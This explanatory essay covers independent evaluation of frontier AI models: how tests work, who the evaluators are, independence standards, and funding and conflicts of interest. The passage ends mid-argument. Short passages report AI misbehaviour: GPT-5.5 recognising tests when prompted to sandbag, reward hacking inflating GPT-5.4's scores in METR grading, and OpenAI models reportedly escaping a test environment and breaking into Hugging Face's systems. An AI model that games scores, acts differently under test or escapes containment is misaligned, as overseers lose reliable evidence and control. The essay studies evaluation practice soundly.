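# Independent evaluation of frontier AI: who pays for it, how the tested system is recorded, and why negative results should be published

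## What independent evaluation is and who carries it out

Independent evaluation of frontier AI is the testing of the most capable AI models by people outside the companies that build them. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the cut-off at one year behind the leading systems. Before releasing a model, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind want to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users or works around human oversight. They do most of this testing themselves, but a few outside nonprofits, companies and government institutes also do some, usually with the developer's permission and often on its terms. Some of their findings appear in the system card, a report on the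 model and its safety tests that the developer publishes when it releases the model.

### What an evaluation consists of

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a common format called "capture the flag". The evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system, and the model has to find it. Suppose an evaluator writes 40 such tasks. The evaluator gives the model a prompt explaining the goal and a program that passes the model's commands to the target machine and returns the output. The model tries each task five times, and a grading script checks whether the text it submits matches the flag. If 90 of the 200 attempts succeed, the score is 45%.

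That number depends on more than the model. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act in several steps. (OpenAI and some others say "harness".) A model may finish a task only when its scaffold keeps a record of failed attempts. Elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts, can also change the result a lot. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI cyber test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget tried.

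"The model" can refer to any of several checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that the developer saves during training. The checkpoint an evaluator tests in March may differ from the one customers get in April.

Many test questions have no single correct answer to check for. For written answers about laboratory work, UK AISI has experts write a marking guide, uses a second model to grade answers against it, and calibrates that grader with scores from human experts. It also has specialists probe a model by hand for hours, and runs studies that compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These studies come closest to measuring the main concern, what a person could do with the model, but they are slow. UK AISI therefore uses the automated tests to decide what to investigate further,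 and warns against making strong claims from them alone.

### Four activities that people confuse

Developers test their own models to inform their own decisions. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers, describes the usual routine. An internal team checks whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with weapons development. If it does, the company adds safeguards and tests them.

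In a third-party evaluation, an organisation other than the developer tests the model. It may repeat the developer's tests, apply its own methods to the same question, or supply expertise the developer lacks. It does not always need the developer's permission. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of models that were already public. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards off, without permission.

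An audit verifies a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. An evaluator might measure how often a model finds the flag in a capture-the-flag test, while an auditor checks whether the company tested the model it said it tested, followed its own release policy and guarded the weights against theft. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast similarly said that an audit can cover a company's practices and how its staff operate, as well as what the model does. People confuse the two often enough that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had a public correction made. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had never meant to claim to have audited anything. Its work has since moved closer to auditing. Brundage and colleagues count its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance,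 but they hold that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist.

State institutes also test models, and they can draw on secret intelligence that other evaluators lack, such as who is trying to build a weapon and where they get stuck. They do not license models. UK AISI considers the science too young for evaluations to certify that a system is safe, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary. Brundage and colleagues think governments should not take over the auditing as well, because most struggle to hire and keep specialists, and one institution would hold too much power over AI oversight. They want private auditors under public supervision, roughly as company accounts are audited.

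### The main evaluators

Beth Barnes, the founder of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a third party should be developing evaluations, TIME reported. METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own and reviews companies' risk reports. It lists pre-release evaluations of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among its 2026 work.

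Apollo Research, which began in May 2023 (Apollo Research, 2024), looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies model behaviour such as deception and manipulation and builds open tools for this work. SecureBio works on biological risk, and OpenAI used its Virology Capabilities Test as one of the outside benchmarks for GPT-5.

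In government, the UK AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) has built up its testing team since November 2023. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the US AI Safety Institute, tests models for cyber, chemical, biological and other national-security risks. An early member of the US institute told Lawfare that other countries set up their own institutes after watching these two. An international network now links the institutes.

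In autumn 2026 several of the private organisations also became embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a developer and can access some of its internal systems. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### Why outsiders should test, and why developers want to do most of it

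The case for outside evaluation is that the developer, which knows more about its model than anyone else, also has the most to lose from a bad result. It might face a late release, an expensive fix, or a rival that gets to market first. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling whether a good result is accurate or just convenient for the developer. This problem can arise without anyone lying. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early to keep a launch date.

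OpenAI credits CAISI with finding two new security vulnerabilities in its ChatGPT Agent product, which the company fixed within one business day of being told, and UK AISI with more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. This is decent evidence that an outside team catches what the developer's own team missed, but weaker evidence that outside evaluation counters the developer's conflict of interest, since OpenAI had every reason to want to know about these flaws and could fix them without giving up a launch.

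Developers reply that outside tests should complement their own and not replace them, partly because of the developers' expertise. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know how dangerous a bad actor could make the model with further training. The experiment needed infrastructure that few organisations outside the large laboratories have, so OpenAI ran it and asked outsiders to review the method. OpenAI adopted some of the changes they recommended and gave reasons for rejecting the rest.

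Evaluators also need good security, because an unreleased model without its safeguards is worth stealing and each outside tester with access gives attackers another place to steal it from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up charges on it. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses.

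Evaluation also takes time. UK AISI's quickest automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and a report. Its deepest tests, which involve expert probing and sometimes studies of human users, take several weeks, which is long for a company with a release date to wait.

All of this supports letting developers run many of the tests, but it is a much weaker reason to rely on their word about the results. The gpt-oss case suggests that a company can do the expensive work while outsiders check the method and publish their assessment of it. As for the security worry, financial auditors and penetration testers (people whom companies hire to break into their own systems) routinely handle secrets under contract. Anthropic now makes a similar argument. It says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or competitors,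 so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions.

For now, a developer can also decline outside evaluation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that safety testing depends on companies working voluntarily with outside evaluators. Anthropic and other companies have since signed a White House accord pledging to work with external auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge still leaves most of the terms to be set by contract.

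### One engagement from contract to publication

For example, a developer with a new model nearly ready might have an outside organisation test it for cyber skills. The details of these engagements vary, but most go through the same stages, and at each stage someone can influence the result.

Independent evaluations start with an agreement. The developer chooses whom to approach, and the two sides agree on the question, the dates and the payment. The evaluator's strongest bargaining power at this stage is that it can refuse to sign. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such terms in unusual detail. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI offers all of them compensation, in cash or in free use of its models, though some decline, and no payment depends on the findings. The developer may also influence which individuals take part. Under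 the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each staff member who comes on site.

The developer decides nearly everything about a tester's access. It chooses which checkpoint to share, and until recently that was often the final one, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). This leaves little time to act on bad results. But in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the launch candidates. The developer also decides whether the safeguards stay on. If a model refuses to attack the target machine, the tester learns something about its refusals but almost nothing about its ability to carry out the attack. UK AISI therefore asks for a "helpful-only" version,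 which answers any request, as well as the version the public will get.

The evaluator mostly decides the test plan. UK AISI writes its plan before it starts testing the model. The plan covers the tasks, the human or model baselines, and the scoring rules, and includes a draft of the report with the kind of headline AISI expects. Only the final prompts and settings stay open, because they depend on how the model behaves. Fixing the scoring rules in advance makes it harder for an evaluator to drift towards rules that give more striking results, and easier to resist a company that wants gentler ones. The developer still influences the plan through its launch date, since an evaluator with only ten days before launch can't run tests that take several weeks.

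During elicitation, the evaluator tries to get the model's best performance on practice tasks, which it keeps separate from the test tasks so that the practice does not inflate the score. The result depends heavily on the evaluator's skill and budget, and on help from the developer, whose engineers know which prompts and scaffolds suit the model. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on elicitation and asks those who measure capability to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This should reduce the risk of underrating a model, but it also gives the company some influence over the method.

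Then the evaluator runs the tests. Whoever pays for the computing time limits the number of attempts. If the tests run on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see the tasks, and UK AISI wants guarantees that companies will not log them. The model can also distort the result if it recognises a test and behaves differently. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reasons to score badly on purpose, and that the model answered correctly anyway. But in 52% of those samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it took the situation for a test, compared with none in the comparison runs. It is hard to say what the model would have done without that suspicion.

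Grading often requires evaluators to judge which successes should count. When METR tested GPT-5.4, counting every success implied that the model could handle tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then read the transcripts and found that some of the successes were reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

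The evaluator drafts its report and decides how strong a claim to make. It might write "the model cannot do this" or "the model did not do this with our scaffold and our budget" based on the same data. If the score was still rising when the money ran out, the data support only the second claim.

The draft then goes to the company. OpenAI reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and its sample contract requires written approval before a tester publishes. Some review is reasonable, since evaluators make mistakes and see trade secrets. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

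Publication can mean a full report by the evaluator, a short summary written by the developer in its system card, or both. Brundage and colleagues found, as of December 2025, that system cards often left out the method and sometimes did not name the evaluator, so readers could not contact the evaluator with questions. Different readers may also get different versions of the findings. At the end of Transluce's pilot, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, while the public report will contain no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

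## What makes an evaluator independent

A developer can influence nearly every stage of an outside evaluation, yet companies, evaluators and lawmakers all call these evaluations independent. The word has begun to have legal significance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI obliges signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Participants in a workshop at the EU's AI Office discussed what that should mean in practice, and the office summarises the workshop in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

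*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. It is difficult to decide which influence is undue, because every evaluator depends on somebody for money, models and staff. It therefore helps to consider each kind of dependence separately.

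### Five kinds of independence

An evaluator is financially independent of a developer if neither its income nor its staff's wealth depends on the developer or on the test results. Financial independence is a matter of degree. Pay that depends on a good result creates an obvious conflict of interest, but Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that an ordinary commission from the developer can create one too.

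Organisational independence concerns who owns and controls the evaluator. A developer that appointed the evaluator's board could change the evaluator's priorities or replace its director without altering a report. Control by one of the developer's competitors would also be a problem, because the competitor would benefit from a harsh verdict.

Editorial independence means that the evaluator decides what the report says. The developer may correct factual errors and protect real secrets, but it cannot remove a finding because it is embarrassing. METR had editorial independence for its Frontier Risk Report, which drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI but did not need their approval. Charnock and colleagues observe that the published version still omits some supporting context without marking each omission.

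Operational independence depends on who controls the model access, the computing power and the test design. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, lists part of this, "methodological independence", among the benefits of outside assessment. Operational independence also depends on whether the evaluator can keep its tests private, because a developer that sees the prompts could train its next model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) covers a pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind staff members, Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts.

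The last kind is social or ideological, and it is the hardest to check. Friendships, career hopes and shared beliefs can bias an evaluator towards one result. Embedded evaluators are especially exposed because they spend months alongside the people whose work they judge. Charnock et al. suggest rotating them between reviews or, if there are too few to rotate, having colleagues who are not embedded review their findings periodically.

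An evaluator can be independent in one respect but not in another. It might write its own report on tests that the developer chose, or design its own tests and then lose the right to publish the results. It can also be independent of the developer but depend heavily on a donor, a government or another evaluator.

### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is the closest thing the field has to an agreed standard. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published it on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, so evaluators largely wrote the rules that others are meant to judge them by. SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, presents the standard's requirements under five headings.

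The first requirement is sufficient access and resources. As Adan and colleagues summarize it, an evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally have access to its internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore and rerun tests, and enough time to be thorough. Without this requirement, a developer could allow a test too weak to find anything and then present the result as reassuring. SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will get, plus a version without safety filters or safety training. If its access was too limited to judge something relevant, SecureBio has to mention that in its public report.

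The second heading covers conflicts of interest. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the matters AEF-1 deals with include recusal, in which a person with a conflict steps aside, and pay that depends on the findings. AEF-1 apparently allows ordinary fees, since SecureBio follows the standard and asks companies to cover the costs of testing for some engagements. SecureBio discloses in each report whether it took funding, and it refuses any funding that depends on the results.

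Under the third heading, analytic autonomy, the evaluator controls the test's scope and methods and the presentation of the results. This is meant to stop a developer from steering the test towards questions it expects to pass, or softening the interpretation afterwards. SecureBio still shows companies its reports before publication so they can flag confidential business information.

The fourth heading is transparent methods and results, which let readers judge the work themselves. SecureBio reports which evaluations it ran, which scaffolds, tools and settings it used, and how long it had access. A reader can then see, for instance, that a low score came from a short test with a weak scaffold.

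The fifth heading is the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio withholds material that could help someone cause biological harm, as well as protected intellectual property. But developers have no authority to redact its results to hide a poor performance, and SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. Without these rules, a developer could use security as a pretext for removing unfavorable results.

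Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher and critic of the Forum, thinks the conflict rules are far too weak. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar competitors from controlling them. He also objects that the standard is lenient about family and friends, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

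Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented family. Andy and his sister found an AI company, and their father invests in it. Andy gives his sister his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from his father's charity. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to match what he gave up. He also worries that if he writes a harsh report, he will lose both the job and any future invitation to evaluate. Despite these ties, Andy formally owns no part of the company and works for an outside organisation.

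Most of these gaps look fixable. The Forum could extend its checks to the past few years and to job offers, and it could ask donors to declare their holdings. But no declaration by the evaluator can remove the worry about future invitations, because the developer decides whether to invite the evaluator again.

### The open letter of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, the Forum published an open letter with five conditions for making such evaluations credible. More than 200 people have now signed it in a personal capacity, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the leaders of several evaluation organisations. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) can be summarised as follows:

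1. Evaluators should be "meaningfully independent". They keep full editorial control, and they disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. A frontier company may not own or govern the evaluator, give it other significant business, or make any reward depend on its findings. This closes off the main ways in which a company could buy a result.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. This guards against one team's blind spots, and makes it harder for a company to rely on a single friendly evaluator.
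3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should have direct contact with the company's board, and be able to publish their evidence after a time-limited review. That review may protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The danger here is that management filters, delays or buries bad news.
4. Companies should not retaliate against an evaluator for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. The signatories want protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that an evaluator can count on even after a harsh report. Otherwise evaluators may censor themselves, which outsiders would probably never notice.
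5. Evaluators should get the access that highly privileged employees have, including private conversations with relevant staff, though not customers' sensitive data. A company could otherwise choose which evidence they see.

The fourth condition comes closest to solving the problem of future invitations, but a company can still decline to renew an arrangement without suing anyone or cutting off a grant. Charnock and colleagues describe a related weakness in one-off assessments, which companies may be more willing to commission when they expect favourable findings. A long-term commitment to host evaluators would help with both problems, especially if the company could end it only for stated reasons.

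The Forum does not present the list as complete, and its signatories want conditions like these standardised and enforced. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to apply AEF-1 to their own work, but for now the conditions are only requests that companies can refuse.

### Hard cases

An evaluator might take no fee but run its tests on computing credits from the company it is testing. The African research community Masakhane did this with Uhura, a benchmark that tests scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages. The team tested OpenAI and Anthropic models using free credits from OpenAI, where several of the co-authors worked. The team designed the test and published the results, but the companies could have ended its access at any time. Adan and colleagues rate Uhura's independence as "partial", which seems right.

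In such a case, it matters most whether the company can take the credits back. If it hands over a fixed amount before testing starts and cannot reclaim it, the evaluator risks nothing in this evaluation by reporting a bad result. The evaluator may still worry about the next one. This is Meredith Whittaker's worry about "structural capture", as Adan and colleagues present it: researchers who need industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access, even when nobody censors them.

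A consultancy that also sells other services to the company may earn far more from those than from the evaluation, and its partners can feel pressure to protect that business even if nobody at the company mentions it. The open letter would rule out this arrangement if the other business is "significant", but nobody has yet settled how much that is. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture, a large consultancy, to create an evaluation practice. Financial auditing has much firmer rules. A registered American audit firm must describe in writing every relationship that might reasonably bear on its independence, both before accepting a client and every year after that.

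A nonprofit whose donors hold a strong view of AI risk may be biased even if it owes the developer nothing. A donor who believes AI could cause a catastrophe might prefer evaluators who find danger, while a donor with shares in an AI company has a reason to prefer the opposite, and one person can have both motives. This bias will probably affect the choice of questions more than the scores. An evaluator funded to study bioweapons will study them, and how the same model screens job applicants may go unexamined. One useful test is whether the donors would keep paying after several years of null results.

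No AI developer funds or controls the government institutes. But UK AISI and CAISI test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so neither is fully independent if independence includes being able to choose a target without the provider's approval and test it aggressively without risking future access. They also answer to governments, which may want their country's AI companies to succeed. A law guaranteeing access would end the reliance on voluntary agreements, but it would not remove this possible conflict of interest.

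Many people in this field used to work for AI companies. MINT Research notes that Miles Brundage, who runs the auditing institute AVERI, led policy research and AGI readiness teams at OpenAI. METR's founder also came from OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues think that barring everyone with past ties would be impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the expertise. A past job seems less worrying than what remains of it, such as unsold shares, a hope of returning or a grudge. An evaluator who is about to join the company may be a more serious problem. Nuclear regulation, banking supervision and auditing address this with cooling-off periods, during which people may not take a job with an organisation they have just inspected.

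### Shared funders, staff and beliefs

These cases each concern a single evaluator. A broader objection is that the evaluators resemble each other too much. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published in November, maps the ties between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. Many members received early funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the work on AI risk. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators.

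One example is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a Forum member. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a research centre and a philanthropy that Bak-Coleman links to effective altruism, and co-founded a forecasting institute. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was once a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the charities that support the inspectors of those companies.

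The essay gives no example of these ties changing a finding, so it is weak evidence that any particular evaluation is biased. The argument is stronger on public trust, which is Bak-Coleman's main point. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy includes a test for individual staff members, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published the conflict in full. Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole network.

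Such a monoculture also makes evaluators more likely to miss the same dangers. Suppose two evaluators each have a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous behaviour. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only one time in 25. But if they learned the same methods and share the same assumptions about where danger lies, both may miss it nearly one time in five, so the second evaluator adds very little. This can happen even when evaluators are honest and free of any company's influence.

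*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies, and that critics have singled out people at the evaluator METR for their ties to effective altruism. One example is METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lead investigator is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended, and that it takes no funding from frontier laboratories. Curi reports no sign that the marriage affected the findings.

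The two main suspicions about evaluators imply opposite biases. Evaluators protecting friends at the laboratories would tend to understate the danger, while those committed to a belief in catastrophe would tend to overstate it. Both suspicions could be true of different people or on different questions, but each needs its own evidence.

Evaluators and their defenders offer several answers to concerns about conflicts of interest, including disclosure and recusal. Disclosure is easy and lets readers discount a report as they see fit, but the conflict remains, and readers may not know how much to discount. Recusal removes the conflicted person, which works well for a marriage or a shareholding but badly for a belief that everyone in the organisation holds, since nobody would be left to do the evaluation.

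Using several evaluators, as the open letter proposes, is a better way to address shared beliefs, provided that the evaluators differ. Two organisations with the same funders and training would meet the letter's wording on numbers but do little about the monoculture. A company could instead pair a group that worries about catastrophic risk with, for example, a university team that studies everyday harms and doubts the catastrophic scenarios. Where the two agreed, readers on both sides would have more reason to believe them.

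The strongest reply to doubts about an evaluator's motives may be that others can check its findings. If an evaluator publishes its tasks, its scoring rules and enough of its data, a sceptic can look for mistakes instead of speculating about motives. But much of the evidence on frontier models is confidential, which limits such checks where trust matters most. Checking findings also does nothing about questions that nobody investigated. Kalkar and colleagues want public authorities to set the criteria for which systems need independent evaluation, partly to ease worries about ideological capture. They object to the embedded model for a related reason, because they think evaluation on the companies' terms encourages a narrow, developer-centred view of what evaluation is for. One of them, Rumman Chowdhury, also signed the open letter, so supporting the letter's conditions does not imply being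 satisfied with the embedded model.

### Independence as a property of infrastructure

Adan and colleagues focus more on who controls the things an evaluation needs than on evaluators' motives. Their framework, PAAI, has four parts: power, access, adequacy and independence. Power consists of design authority, over what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, over computing power, data, funding and access to models. Access concerns the terms on which others provide these resources, including for how long. Adequacy concerns whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the setting where people will use the system. Independence is the ability to choose targets, run and repeat tests, publish, and keep going without needing anyone's goodwill.

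Combining the two kinds of power gives four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who designs the tests | Who controls the infrastructure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | Kenya in two joint exercises |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others | Uhura |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Sunbird AI in Uganda |
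| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | EU AI Office in a 2025 test of agents |

Adan and colleagues applied this to twelve African evaluation projects from between November 2022 and December 2025. Only two reached "high" independence: Sunbird AI, which paid for its computing with a foundation grant, and a South African team studying the sentiment of tweets, which used university computers and paid cloud services. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on infrastructure that others could withdraw reached "partial" at most. The researchers acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run tests as part of independence. Because they had only twelve cases, they call it a documented pattern and claim no statistical result.

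An evaluator can take part in a test without controlling it, as Kenya's AI Safety Institute has done. The international network of such institutes has published three joint testing exercises, and Kenya had a documented role in two. In the first of these, in February 2025, Singapore's institute ran two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. It also wrote the guide for human annotators and led the analysis. Kenya annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the section on them. Both models had openly available weights, so no developer was preventing Kenya from running them, but Kenya relied on Singapore's institute to do so.

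Kenya did more in July 2025, when the network tested AI agents. It built ten new tasks, with tools, on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which added regional risks to the exercise. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Of the four institutes outside the leadership that contributed substantially to the design, only Kenya has no record of running a model.

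The automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which model did the grading. In most risk categories, the disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice errors in Kiswahili had little control over the scorer. The public records cannot show that this division of labour caused the errors, but they suggest that Kenya would have had trouble fixing them, since they mention no right for Kenya to rerun the tests or reuse the tools.

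Money may not fully explain this, since there is no record of Canada running models in any of the exercises either. Published reports may leave out some of what participants did, and either country may have chosen its role. The recommendations are sensible in any case. Each participant should get direct access to the models, lead at least one group of tasks and its scoring, and be free to publish separately and keep using what it helped build.

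The framework counts a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. An organisation with a single ideological donor could therefore score well, so the framework does not account for Bak-Coleman's objection. It is more useful for assessing access. Adan and colleagues have not yet applied it to evaluators in rich countries, but under their definitions a team that designs its own tests, publishes freely and relies on a developer for revocable access to unreleased models would rate no higher than "partial". A larger grant would not change that rating, because the developer would still control access to the model.

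## Who pays for evaluation, and how it could be paid for

Developers can influence evaluators through funding as well as access, and they already pay for most testing because they do it themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, provides the best count. It traces every evaluation that developers cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally, and outside evaluators ran the other 166 or so.

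The same outside evaluators keep appearing in different developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. Their funding comes mainly from a small group of charities, companies and governments. Some overlap would arise by chance in such a small field, but the measured overlap was significantly greater. This suggests that several evaluators would be in financial trouble at once if one or two funders withdrew, though it doesn't show that any funder influenced a result.

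The mapping can only include the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. It also counts a quick automated benchmark and a month of expert probing as one evaluation each, so the 68% is not a share of effort or spending.

### What evaluators live on

METR gets nearly all its money from donations. According to figures from METR's tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, it took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, about half of it on pay. METR lists foundations such as Pew and Packard among its supporters, along with people from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free tokens from the companies.

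This policy makes it harder for METR to hire. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder explained that it competes with the laboratories for researchers, and that fundraising limits its hiring now that AI companies pay so much. At the time, METR was open to donations from laboratory employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half its funding. It has since stopped accepting these donations.

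Transluce accepts donations from employees of AI developers. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, it publishes the share of its revenue that comes from these donations each year. In 2025, 6% of its revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unconditional donations. None came from the companies themselves. Transluce may charge developers for evaluations, but had never done so as of November 2026.

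A company can't cancel its employees' donations the way it can cancel a contract. But many of these donors probably own shares in their employer, so a damaging report could reduce how much they can donate. Transluce counts as employees only people who worked for a developer when they donated, so the 32% excludes someone who left a month earlier and kept their shares.

Evaluators also differ on whether to own AI shares. Transluce holds no equity in AI developers, while the research group Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks, holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, according to its *Support us* page. Epoch AI also does paid work for industry and tries to charge at least what consultants would, to avoid subsidising its clients. Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

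Government funding varies a lot by country. Britain launched the taskforce that became UK AISI with £100 million in 2023. The US Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in the 2024 budget, not much more than METR spent that year.

Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would lead work on evaluating Anthropic's models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this. Spread evenly, that is $200 million a year from each, about 24 times what METR spent in 2024.

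Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so each company is an important customer of the other. The announcement came out on the same day as the open letter asking for evaluators with no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

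### What a test costs

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that four people spend six weeks on a cyber test, and each costs $300,000 a year including overheads. Their time costs about $138,000. They run 40 tasks five times each and allow 100 million tokens per attempt, or 20 billion tokens in total. At an assumed average price of $2 per million tokens, the computing costs $40,000. A limit of 10 million tokens per attempt would reduce that to $4,000, but the test might miss abilities that appear only with more tokens. Free tokens are therefore a significant subsidy, especially for the most thorough tests.

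This leaves out the cost of writing the tasks, which someone has to replace as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe a model's score with a simple formula:

score = true quality + systematic bias + noise / B

B is the validity of the test, meaning how well its questions distinguish the leading models from each other. If B halves, the variance of the noise term quadruples. Questions distinguish these models best when their difficulty is close to the limit of what the models can do, so B falls as models improve and the old questions become easy. Few experts can write questions hard enough to replace them, so Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises at an increasing rate as questions get harder.

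They also argue that private test-makers will spend too little on building tests. A good test helps regulators, customers and competing developers, but its maker captures only a fraction of the value, which they call α. Suppose another $1 million of work would make a test worth $3 million more in total, and α is 20%. The maker would get back only $600,000, so it would not do the work, even though society would gain a net $2 million. The result follows almost directly from assuming that α is below 1, and the size of the shortfall depends on how far below. Still, it is a good reason to pay for building tests with public or shared money, however the fees for running them are set.

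### The argument against companies hiring their own evaluators

In the evaluated-party-pays model, a company chooses and pays its own evaluator. The argument that this leads to lenient reports has five premises, some of which are more certain than others.

1. The evaluator wants the company's future business. This is very plausible when there are only a handful of frontier developers, because losing one client could mean losing a third of the income. A consultancy as large as Accenture could survive the loss, although the people running its evaluation practice might not keep their jobs.
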